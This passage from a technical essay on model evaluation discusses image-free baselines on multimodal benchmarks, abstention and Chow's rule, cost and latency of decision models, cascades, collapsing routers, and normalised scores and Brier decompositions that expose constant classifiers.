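| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
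| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The last column uses a correction from *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from both figures before dividing. The correction can make a large difference. In the paper's test of a small model, two benchmarks had almost the same uncorrected ratio, 0.83 and 0.85, but corrected ratios of 0.27 and 0.66.

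Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

Other benchmarks depend on the image to very different degrees. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points on the easiest questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

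### What the result says about the test

A high score without the image shows that much of the benchmark can be passed without looking, but it doesn't explain how. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish what a model already knows from patterns it can learn in the questions. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth.

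On VSI-Bench, whose questions about indoor scenes follow fixed templates, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. The answer to more than half of the counting questions, for example, was "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, the training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. The models probably relied on prior knowledge of the subjects.

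A benchmark can be flawed even if a model scores low on it without the image. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. Training then raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

A model may also score low because it refuses to answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave an empty response to 79% of questions when the image was missing.

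Lucky guesses also matter, especially when researchers use these tests to remove questions from a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 75% of MMMU-Pro. With four options per question, three models guessing independently would eliminate 58%. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter kept only questions the models got wrong without the image, so the new score probably understates what they can do with images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute.

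Repeating the test helps separate lucky passes from real shortcuts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model tested without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only four all three times.

### What it does not say about the model

A model that could pass a test using only part of the input may still use the rest when it is available. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a classifier trained on half the input is a different model from the one being evaluated. Removing half the input from the original model is also inconclusive, because the model may react oddly to incomplete inputs, which were not in its training data. A better test is to change the part of the input that should matter and see whether the model's answer changes.

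Srikanth and Rudinger started with SNLI examples that a simpler model had classified correctly, in many cases from the hypothesis alone. They rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. A model that relied on the hypothesis would mostly repeat the old label and be wrong. The model trained on both sentences was right about 73% of the time, so it was using the premise, but it was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to "follows".

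Elazar and colleagues automated this by replacing the premise with one from another example, which almost always makes "neutral" the correct label, and counted how often a model changed its answer. Models did so in only 47–82% of cases on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, but in about 98% on SQuAD2.0, a reading test. Models trained on only part of the input also scored very highly on SQuAD2.0, so a dataset with this weakness does not always produce models that ignore the rest of the input.

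Adding swapped examples to the training data of one MNLI model left its accuracy at 89.3% but raised the share of swaps to which it responded from 71.5% to 99.7%. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished the two versions. Swapping also misses some failures, because a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass.

The same approach works with images. For 40 medical questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this drop as a sign of brittle reliance on learned associations, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7% on the new images, so GPT-5 must have used the image in at least a third of cases.

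Ye and colleagues build a test entirely from such pairs, each with one question and two images that have different answers. A pair counts as solved only if the model answers correctly for both images. A model that ignores the image always gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero.

In their training experiments, a model trained on ordinary geometry problems with every picture replaced by a grey rectangle, then tested with the real pictures, improved about half as much as a model trained on the real pictures. For a larger model, the figure was 78%, so most of what training had rewarded did not require looking at the picture. They then trained the larger model on scenes in which it had to find a point from a description such as "the lowest point". Its accuracy on new, more crowded scenes rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, and training on grey rectangles produced almost none of this gain.

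## Cost, latency and abstention: how a system can score well by not deciding

No classifier is faster or cheaper than one that never reads its input. The constant filter can return 0.10 before a message has finished arriving, so a developer who considered only speed or price would always choose something like it. A system can also avoid deciding in a less obvious way, by passing difficult cases, or all cases, to a person or a larger model. Its error rate then looks excellent if the evaluation counts only the cases it decided itself, and so does its accuracy if the evaluation credits it with the larger model's answers.

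### Measuring time and money

Latency varies between requests, so evaluators usually report the median and a high percentile such as the 95th, the time within which 95% of answers arrive. They report cost as the price of a fixed number of decisions. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measured latency and cost alongside accuracy for automated gates, the points in a program where a model picks one of several options and the program acts on the answer without asking a person.

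Rafe and Das sent the same requests to eight decision models from six families and to four general language models, and compared them with ordinary classifiers, some trained on each task. One dataset has 2,000 decisions from simulated business workflows, such as whether to pay an invoice, with two to five options each. From CLINC-150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, they used 600 requests that each belong to one of 150 categories, called intents, and 200 that belong to none. They also used four social-science tasks of about 500 texts each, 492 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and 616 banking queries.

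The table shows six of the models. Coverage is the largest share of cases a model could answer with an error rate of at most 5% on those cases. The costs and latencies are for the workflows.

| Model | Accuracy, workflows | Accuracy, intents | Coverage, workflows | Coverage, intents | Cost per million decisions | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (multilingual) | 34.9% | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | $0.90 | 32 ms |
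| this-that-model-1.0 | 59.7% | 86.3% | 4% | 78% | $2.00 | 71 ms |
| Jev | 73.2% | 91.3% | 13% | 93% | $7.90 | 138 ms |
| Kev-9B | 71.2% | 85.0% | 12% | 61% | $14.70 | 590 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.3% | 91.2% | 42% | 86% | $58.10 | 997 ms |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.1% | 94.2% | 12% | 97% | $62.30 | 28,464 ms |

The first four are decision models and the last two are language models. Rafe and Das read the probability of each option directly from Qwen, while Gemma wrote out its answers and probabilities as text. The reference answers for the workflows came from another language model, which agreed with itself only 73.5% of the time, so small differences in the workflow column mean little.

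Laya was the fastest and cheapest model, but on the workflows it did worse than a baseline that ignored the input and scored 47.0%. On the intents it did no better than chance, yet its calibration error was 0.031, almost the same as Jev's 0.032, so calibration would not have revealed the failure either. The cause was a limit on how much text Laya accepts for the options. It was right 94.3% of the time with five options, but with 150 the descriptions no longer fitted, and it chose largely by position in the list.

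Latency and cost can change considerably with the setup. Jev's median latency on the same 40 requests was 139 ms from one location and 248 ms from another. Its provider charges by input length, and a request that lists 150 intents is much longer than a workflow question, so a million decisions cost $109.50 for intents and $7.90 for workflow questions. For models on rented hardware, the cost per decision depends on how busy the hardware is. A million workflow decisions by this-that-model-1.0 cost $2 if the processor was always busy, but $8, about the same as Jev, if it was busy only a quarter of the time.

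Batching, or processing many requests together, lowers the cost but can lengthen the wait. If a batch of 100 requests takes 10 seconds, the average is 0.1 seconds per request, but every user waits 10 seconds. Rafe and Das took the language models' costs from batches and the decision models' costs from single requests, which somewhat favours the language models on price. They measured the latencies in the table by sending requests to every model one at a time. Each workflow request contains five questions, and Gemma had to write a separate reply to each, which is largely why it took 28 seconds.

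### When to refer a case

Abstention means declining to decide a case and passing it to a person or another model. A system can push its error rate to zero by deciding almost nothing, so an evaluator needs both its coverage, which is the share of cases it decided, and its error rate on those cases. If the constant filter let ten random messages through and referred the other 990, it would have about a 35% chance of making no errors.

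Whether referring a case is worthwhile depends on its price. Suppose a wrong decision costs *E*, a referral costs *R*, and the classifier's preferred answer has a probability *c* of being correct. Deciding then has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*E*, so the system should refer the case when

(1 − *c*)*E* > *R*, or equivalently *c* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper. For simplicity, we assume here that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that the person who receives the case always gets it right.

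If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a referral, a filter should decide only when its confidence is above 80%. The table shows the results of applying this rule to each of the three filters, using that filter's own scores.

| Policy | Referred | Decided | Errors | Error rate on decided cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant filter | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Two-score filter | 160 | 840 | 28 | 3.3% | 60 |
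| Shifted filter | 840 | 160 | 88 | 55% | 256 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 200 |

The constant filter gives every message a 90% probability of being harmless, so it decides every case. If a referral cost less than 0.10, it would refer every case. The two-score filter refers only low-confidence cases. The shifted filter blocks, with high confidence, the 160 messages that most need a second look and refers the other 840, which are nearly all harmless. This costs more than having no filter, yet its AUC is the same as the two-score filter's.

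In the gates study, Jev and Qwen were both right on about 73% of the workflow decisions, but at a 5% error rate Jev could decide 13% of them and Qwen 42%, abstaining on the rest. On the social-science tasks, no model could decide more than 17% at that error rate, except two that had trained on the same collection of emotion labels.

These coverages are slightly optimistic because Rafe and Das chose the thresholds using the test cases themselves. With a threshold chosen on separate data, Jev decided 17% of the workflow cases but missed the target, with an error rate of 5.8%. Rafe and Das also tried a stricter procedure that tests 50 possible thresholds and accepts one only if there is 90% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%. Jev's coverage then fell from 93% to 53% on the intents and to 8% on the workflows. For most models, no threshold was accepted on the workflows, so they could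 meet the guarantee only by deciding nothing.

A threshold can also fail on cases that have no correct option. When Rafe and Das set the threshold for an error rate of about 5% on ordinary requests, Jev answered 92% of them but assigned an intent to 31% of the requests that had none. Kev-9B made that mistake on only 1.5% of the requests without an intent, but it answered just 61% of the ordinary ones. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced Jev's rate of wrongly assigned intents from 31% to 19.5% and barely changed how many ordinary requests it answered.

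### How often models guess when they do not know

The same problem affects tests of factual knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, a model can decline to answer questions. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. In September 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but was not among the top three on accuracy or overall score. A model that got 2% of the questions right, 1% wrong and declined the rest would also have a rate of about 1%.

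An updated version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, appeared in October. By the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Neither was among the top three on accuracy, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68%. The overall score, called the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. One can use it to work out the other figures for two of the models, rounded here:

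| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Declines every question | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Claude answered more questions correctly, but when it lacked the answer it usually guessed instead of abstaining. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and Gemini scores higher. If a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, Claude would be more useful.

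Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, point out that comparing models by accuracy also treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention. They consider this one of the worst choices, since most of the business systems they have encountered refer uncertain cases to people. If wrong answers count as worse than abstentions, a model can have negative value, meaning that the company would be better off without it.

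Even a net score does not fully rule out the trivial solution. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap model handles each case first and escalates it to a more expensive one if its confidence is below a threshold. Rafe and Das compare the price of a cascade with the price of using the second model for everything:

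cost fraction = (*k*₁ + *e* × *k*ₑ) / *k*₂.

*k*₁ is the first model's average cost per case, *e* is the share of cases it escalates, *k*ₑ is the second model's average cost on the escalated cases, and *k*₂ is its average cost over all cases. The cascade's accuracy is the first model's accuracy plus *e* times the second model's accuracy minus the first's, both measured on the escalated cases. The cascade is therefore more accurate than the first model alone only if the second model is more accurate on the escalated cases. It is more accurate than the second model alone only if the first model is more accurate on the cases it keeps.

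The threshold has two degenerate settings. If it is so low that no input reaches the second model, the cascade is just the cheap model. If it is so high that every input does, the cascade has the same accuracy as the second model but costs more, because the first model still has to run. If the first model costs a tenth as much as the second, the cost fraction is 0.1 for escalating nothing and 1.1 for escalating everything. Minimising cost alone leads to the first setting, and maximising accuracy alone can lead to the second.

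Rafe and Das chose each threshold for accuracy on held-out data, preferring less escalation when there was a tie. These are some of the results:

| Task | First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows | Laya (multilingual) | Jev | 34.9% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 100% | 1.11 |
| Workflows | Nimble-9B | Jev | 68.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 86% | 7.55 |
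| Workflows | Jev | Gemma-4-31B | 73.2% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Intents | this-that-model-1.0 | Jev | 86.3% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 25% | 0.43 |
| Intents | this-that-model-1.0 | Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Intents | Jev | Gemma-4-31B | 91.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 26% | 0.64 |

In the first row, Laya escalated practically every case. Someone who saw only the cascade's accuracy of 73.2% could not tell that Laya contributed nothing and raised the cost by 11%. Nimble-9B is a reasonable model by itself, but it costs nearly seven times as much per decision as Jev, so using it to save on calls to Jev makes no sense.

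The cascades from this-that-model-1.0 worked much better on the intents. Jev was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the small model on the quarter of requests passed to it, and the small model was at least about as accurate as Jev on the rest. The 1.3-point gain over Jev alone is eight requests out of 600 and could be due to chance, but the cascade also cost less than half as much. The small model had an advantage because it descends from one trained on CLINC-150. On the workflows, where it had no such training, it passed 94% of the cases to Jev, and the cascade cost 1.19 times as much as Jev alone.

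Whether a cost fraction below 1 saves the operator money depends on what the operator would otherwise use. The cascade from Jev to Gemma costs $186 per million requests, which is 0.64 times the cost of Gemma but more than the $109.50 that Jev alone costs.

Escalation can also add delays that median latency doesn't show. When this-that-model-1.0 handled requests first, the median was 153 ms with either Jev or Gemma as the second model, because most requests never reached the second model. The 95th percentile was 320 ms with Jev and 1,039 ms with Gemma, compared with 212 ms for Jev alone. The Gemma figure is an average over a batch, so a single user could wait longer.

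None of these cascades matched DeBERTa-v3-large, a comparatively small classifier that Rafe and Das trained on each task. It got 95.3% of the intents and 79.3% of the workflows right, taking about 58 ms per request. An operator with enough labelled examples and a stable set of options may therefore need neither a decision model nor a cascade.

### Routers that always choose the same model

A router is a classifier whose classes are other models. Unlike a cascade, it usually chooses a model using only the query, before any model has answered. *LLMRouter* (2026), a software toolkit for building and comparing routers, includes one that predicts whether a small model will be sufficient and another that writes out the name of the model it selects. A router is meant to send easy queries to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models, but one that sends every query to the same model is a constant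 classifier.

In *When Routing Collapses*, Lai and Ye (2026) found that many routers come close to this. They used RouterBench, a collection of queries with recorded answers and costs from 11 models, and set a budget per query for each router. As the budget rose, the share of queries the routers sent to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model, approached 100%. An ideal router with access to every result in advance would have sent it fewer than 20%. The collapse also occurred when routers were tested on their own training queries, so a failure to generalise cannot be the only cause.

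They trace the problem to a mismatch between what routers learn and what they have to decide. Most routers predict a score for each model and select the model with the highest. But when the budget allowed every model, the two best models tied on 94.9% of the queries. The ideal router breaks ties by choosing the cheaper model, but predicted scores are almost never equal, so this rule rarely applies to them. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and a cheap one 70%, and the router cannot tell which queries are easy. It will predict 0.80 and 0.70 for each query and choose the strong model every time, even when both would be right.

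Lai and Ye showed that adding random noise to the true scores pushes even the ideal router towards the strongest model. But random errors alone should spread the choices over all the tied models, so they do not fully explain why one model is chosen almost every time. A later version of the paper also cites a persistent bias towards expensive models as a cause, as in the example above.

Their remedy, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each query instead of predicting a score for each one. In the later version, it also learns to rank the cheaper of two equally good models higher. They also propose a Routing Collapse Index, the share of queries on which a router picks a clearly worse model or fails to pick a cheaper one that would have done about as well.

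In the first version of the paper, EquiRouter matched GPT-4's performance at about 17% lower cost than the best earlier router. In the later version, which used a different test setup, the saving was 8.6% on RouterBench and between 1.3% and 11.2% on three other benchmarks. EquiRouter also cost 11% less on RouterBench than sending every query to the strongest model, while most earlier routers never matched that model's performance at any budget. Removing the preference for cheaper models raised EquiRouter's cost on RouterBench only slightly, so most of the improvement there came from other parts of the design.

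Routers can also learn to send almost every query to the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest of several models was the correct choice for 79.3% of 3,000 test instructions. Three trained routers all scored 79.3% and almost never chose another model. Their score was the same whether they received all 13 features of the query, only its length, or everything except its length. This is the accuracy paradox again, and it can lead to many avoidable errors. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models the router chose answered 39.2% of the questions correctly, although about 83.3% were answered correctly by at least one available model.

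Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, use the term "routing collapse" differently, for a router that does badly on new kinds of queries. They attribute this to the training labels, which may name a model that was right by chance when several models answered correctly. Their method groups similar queries and gives each correct model a share of the label based on how well it does across the group. The resulting router performed 7.8% better on average than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the models it could choose. It does not take price into account, so it does not prevent overuse of an expensive model. Lu and colleagues describe its routing latency of 1.13 seconds as almost no overhead, which may be true for a long answer but not for a gate that Jev could handle in 138 ms.

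A router has to beat random routing as well as other routers. If a random half of the queries go to a strong model and the rest to a cheap one, average accuracy and cost fall halfway between those of the two models, without anything having read the queries. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) compared commercial routers with random routing and found several recurring faults, including ignoring how difficult a query is. But a simple two-model router designed to avoid these faults did no better than random routing, within the margin of error. Even with perfect knowledge of difficulty, adding more models to a well-chosen pair gained at most one percentage point.

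If cost does not matter, the baseline for a router is the best single model. None of the routers in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) beat that baseline on queries unlike their training data. To beat it, a router has to recognise queries that the best model gets wrong and a generally weaker model gets right. Some of the weaker model's correct answers may be luck, because a language model can answer the same query correctly once and wrongly the next time. The ideal routers in these comparisons get credit for lucky answers, so their scores probably overstate what a real router could achieve.

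Always making the same choice may be the best policy when the query contains too little information to predict which model will succeed. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a router that could skip or repeat individual layers of a language model learned to leave them all unchanged. The researchers found ways to make the router vary its choices, but none of these methods improved on the unmodified model.

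## Reference scores, decompositions and decision costs that expose a constant classifier

A router's accuracy means little without the accuracy of the best single model for comparison. Similarly, any classifier's score, such as a Brier score of 0.067, is hard to judge without the score of a model that ignores its input.

### Dividing by the best constant

The simplest comparison divides the model's loss by the lowest loss that any constant classifier could get on the same data. A ratio of 1 means the model does no better than one that ignores its input, and a perfect model has a ratio of 0.

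For log loss and the Brier score, the best constant prediction is the base rate, so the constant filter supplies the reference. For measures of decisions, the reference is whichever fixed decision does best. Ferrer defines the normalised expected cost in this way, and the error rate is the special case in which all errors cost the same. These are the ratios for the three filters:

| Measure | Best constant | Constant filter | Two-score filter | Shifted filter |
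|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.325 | 1 | 0.72 | 3.58 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 1 | 0.74 | 4.26 |
| Error rate at a threshold of 0.50 | 0.100 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

An accuracy of 90% sounds good, while a normalised error rate of 1 plainly doesn't, though both describe the constant filter.

The ratio also makes it easier to compare results from datasets with different base rates. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that the Brier score depends on how common the positive class is. A constant prediction scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive, 0.09 when a tenth are and 0.0099 when only 1% are. A filter that scores 0.009 when 1% of cases are positive is only 9% better than a constant, while the two-score filter is 26% better despite its higher Brier score of 0.067. Many papers report this improvement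 as one minus the ratio, called the scaled Brier score or Brier skill score.

A normalised cost above 1 is a sign that something went wrong after the model produced its scores, because the system could always have made the best constant decision instead. Ferrer notes that, with two classes, changing the threshold is enough to bring the cost down to 1 or less.

Calibration error can't be normalised like this. The best constant has a calibration error of zero, and dividing by zero gives nothing useful.

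### Splitting a score into three parts

The shifted filter's ratio of 4.26 shows that it is worse than a constant, but not why. A filter that had learned nothing and gave random scores could have the same ratio, and it would need a different remedy. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can split the score into three terms:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, traces this decomposition to weather forecasting research of the 1960s and 1970s. It works for any proper scoring rule and requires three numbers. For the shifted filter and the Brier score, they are

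1. the filter's actual score, 0.383,
2. its score after someone replaces each prediction with the share of harmful messages among those that received it, 0.067, and
3. the score of the best constant, 0.090.

Miscalibration is how much the replacement lowers the score, 0.383 − 0.067 = 0.316. Discrimination is how much better the corrected scores are than the constant, 0.090 − 0.067 = 0.023. Uncertainty is the constant's score, 0.090, which depends only on the base rate.

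| Filter | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Two-score | 0 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| Shifted | 0.316 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.383 |

The shifted filter discriminates exactly as well as the two-score filter, and all of its extra loss comes from miscalibration, which recalibration would remove. Recalibration would not improve the constant filter, so its developers need a different model or more informative inputs.

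Dividing the decomposition by the uncertainty gives the ratio from before:

normalised score = 1 + (miscalibration − discrimination) / uncertainty.

A model therefore beats the best constant only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration. A ratio of exactly 1 can come from a constant classifier or from a model whose miscalibration cancels out its discrimination.

### Estimating the terms

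This is easy for the three filters because each uses at most two different scores. A real model may give every message a different score, so an evaluator has to estimate how often messages with a given score are harmful, and the result depends on the estimation method.

Sorting the two-score filter's messages into two bins, one for scores below 0.50 and one for scores above, puts both groups of messages in the lower bin and gives them all a "corrected" score of 0.10. The estimated discrimination is then 0 and the estimated miscalibration is 0.067 − 0.090 = −0.023. Negative miscalibration makes no sense and shows that the bins are too coarse.

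Bins that are too fine cause the opposite error, as they do for ECE, and overstate discrimination. If tiny random changes to the constant filter's scores put every message in its own bin, each corrected score equals that message's outcome. The estimated discrimination is then 0.090, the highest possible value, even though the filter ignores the message.

Resin recommends isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score should never go with a lower frequency of harm. It starts with every score separate and merges neighbours whose frequencies are in the wrong order until every frequency is in order, so nobody has to choose the bins. For the constant filter with its tiny random changes, the estimated discrimination would be about 0.0006 on average, which is close enough to zero.

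The assumption matters when a model gets the order wrong. In the earlier example, 500 messages scored 0.05 and 15% of them were harmful, while another 500 scored 0.15 and 5% were harmful. With one bin for each group, the decomposition is 0.010 − 0.0025 + 0.090. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, which changes it to 0.0075 − 0 + 0.090. Both total 0.0975, but only the binned version credits the filter for separating the groups, even though the filter ranks them in the wrong order.

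Fitting isotonic regression to the same data used for the score also makes a model look slightly better than it is. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) advise fitting the regression on separate data or by cross-fitting, which corrects each part of the data with a fit to the other parts.

### A better calibration error and twice the mistakes

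Resin used the decomposition to re-examine a 2022 finding about image classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas had compared ways of recalibrating networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, using only a calibration error computed class by class. The best method was histogram binning, which sorts the predictions for each class into bins and replaces them with the class's frequency in each bin. It did best without the usual last step, normalisation, which rescales the probabilities for each image so that they add up to 1. Gupta and Ramdas called this one of their most striking findings.

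Resin computed the class-by-class Brier score, its three parts and the accuracy from the published predictions of seven networks. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-100, with all values except accuracy multiplied by 100.

| Recalibration | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.99 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning, not normalised | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.99 | 48.3% |
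| Histogram binning, normalised | 0.532 | 0.036 | 0.494 | 0.99 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, normalised | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.99 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning without normalisation had the lowest calibration error by far, as Gupta and Ramdas had reported, but it more than doubled the Brier score and the number of misclassified images. The ratio of the Brier score to that of the best constant prediction rose from 0.33 to 0.87, so most of what the networks had learned about the images was lost. Binning removes the differences between predictions in the same bin by giving them all the same value.

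Each class makes up 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, so the uncertainty is 0.090, as in the message example. On this dataset, histogram binning raised the Brier score from 0.0078 to 0.0183 and the share of misclassified images from 4.9% to 11.0%.

The split also depends on how calibration is defined. The table uses the weaker, class-by-class definition. Resin repeated the analysis with a stricter one that applies to all the probabilities for an image together. Most of the difference in Brier score between the two versions of histogram binning now counted as miscalibration of the version without normalisation. Its probabilities don't add up to 1, and Resin doubts that anyone could interpret them or use them for decisions.

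### What the scores leave out

Discrimination measures how much a model's scores reveal about the outcome, not how much the input could have revealed. In a minimal example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half the cases have a 90% chance of being positive, the other half have a 10% chance, and the input shows which is which. A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16 worse than that of a model that uses the input to predict 0.9 or 0.1.

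They call this the grouping term, because the model has put cases with different probabilities into one group. It can be large for a useful model too. Suppose the two-score filter's riskier group consists of 80 messages that are really 85% likely to be harmful and 80 that are 5% likely, and an attentive reader could tell them apart. A filter that also did so would lower the Brier score by another 0.16 × 0.4² = 0.026, which is more than the two-score filter improved on the constant. The list of scores and outcomes would not show this, because all 160 messages have a score of 0.45.

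To find out, an evaluator needs the messages themselves, and can, for example, train a stronger reference model on them to see whether it separates messages that share a score. If it does, the filter has lost information. A failure doesn't show that the filter kept everything, because the reference model may be too weak.

Recalibration reduces only miscalibration. To reduce the grouping term, developers have to change the scores themselves. The rest is uncertainty that even the full input does not resolve, and they can reduce it only with better inputs, such as the sender's history or the rest of the conversation.

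### Putting a price on errors

Whether a filter is worth using depends on how bad each kind of error is, so none of this settles it. Ferrer gives an example, with the same class sizes as the message data, in which a system misses 10 of the 100 positive cases and raises 90 false alarms. It makes 100 errors, as many as a system that never flags anything, so its normalised error rate is 1. But its F1 is 0.64, while the best a constant classifier can achieve is 0.18, by flagging everything.

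Many people would agree with the F1 result here, because the system catches 90% of the positive cases. Ferrer objects that F1 reaches this result indirectly, by rewarding the system for flagging many cases. Stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm would be more transparent. If a miss is weighted twice as heavily as a false alarm, the normalised cost is 110/200 = 0.55.

Suppose that the operator of the message filter decides that letting a harmful message through is as bad as blocking five harmless ones. Letting through a message with harm probability *p* has an expected cost of 5*p*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is cheaper when

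5*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/6.

The same calculation works for any ratio of harms. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as doing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.20.

With a threshold of 1/6, the filters have these costs:

| Filter | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Normalised cost |
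|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (blocks nothing) | 100 | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| Two-score | 28 | 88 | 228 | 0.46 |
| Shifted (blocks everything) | 0 | 900 | 900 | 1.8 |

The two-score filter cuts the cost by more than half. If both kinds of error cost the same, the same decisions would cost 116, while letting everything through would cost 100. Whether the filter is useful therefore depends on the cost of a miss.

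Whether the filter beats blocking nothing also depends on the base rate. Ferrer points out that evaluators can measure the error rate within each class and weight these rates by the base rate they expect in practice, without changing the test data. The two-score filter misses 28% of harmful messages and blocks 9.8% of harmless ones. If only 2% of messages were harmful, blocking the riskier group would cost 124 per 1,000 messages (28 for missed harmful messages and 96 for blocked harmless ones), while blocking nothing would cost 100. Below a base rate of about 2.6%, the operator would be better off switching the filter off, unless someone corrected its scores for the lower base rate. No score would then exceed the blocking threshold of 1/6, so the filter would block nothing.

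### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the same idea as a benefit. They count correctly treated patients and subtract the unnecessary treatments, converted into the same unit. At a threshold *t*, a decision-maker is indifferent between treating and not treating someone with probability *t*, so a false positive must cancel out *t*/(1 − *t*) of a true positive. With *n* cases,

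net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

At a threshold of 1/6, each false alarm cancels a fifth of the benefit of catching one harmful message. The two-score filter has a net benefit of 0.072 − 0.088/5 = 0.054. Blocking nothing has a net benefit of 0, and blocking everything has 0.100 − 0.900/5 = −0.08. The two-score filter therefore has the same net benefit as one that caught 54 of the 100 harmful messages with no false alarms.

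Net benefit contains the same information as the total cost. It equals the base rate minus the cost per message divided by the cost of a miss, for example 0.100 − 0.228/5 = 0.054. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because the best constant classifier always scores 1, whereas its net benefit varies. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0, but treating everybody scores more than 0 when the cost of treatment is low compared with that of a missed case. A model can therefore have a positive net benefit and still be worse than treating everybody.

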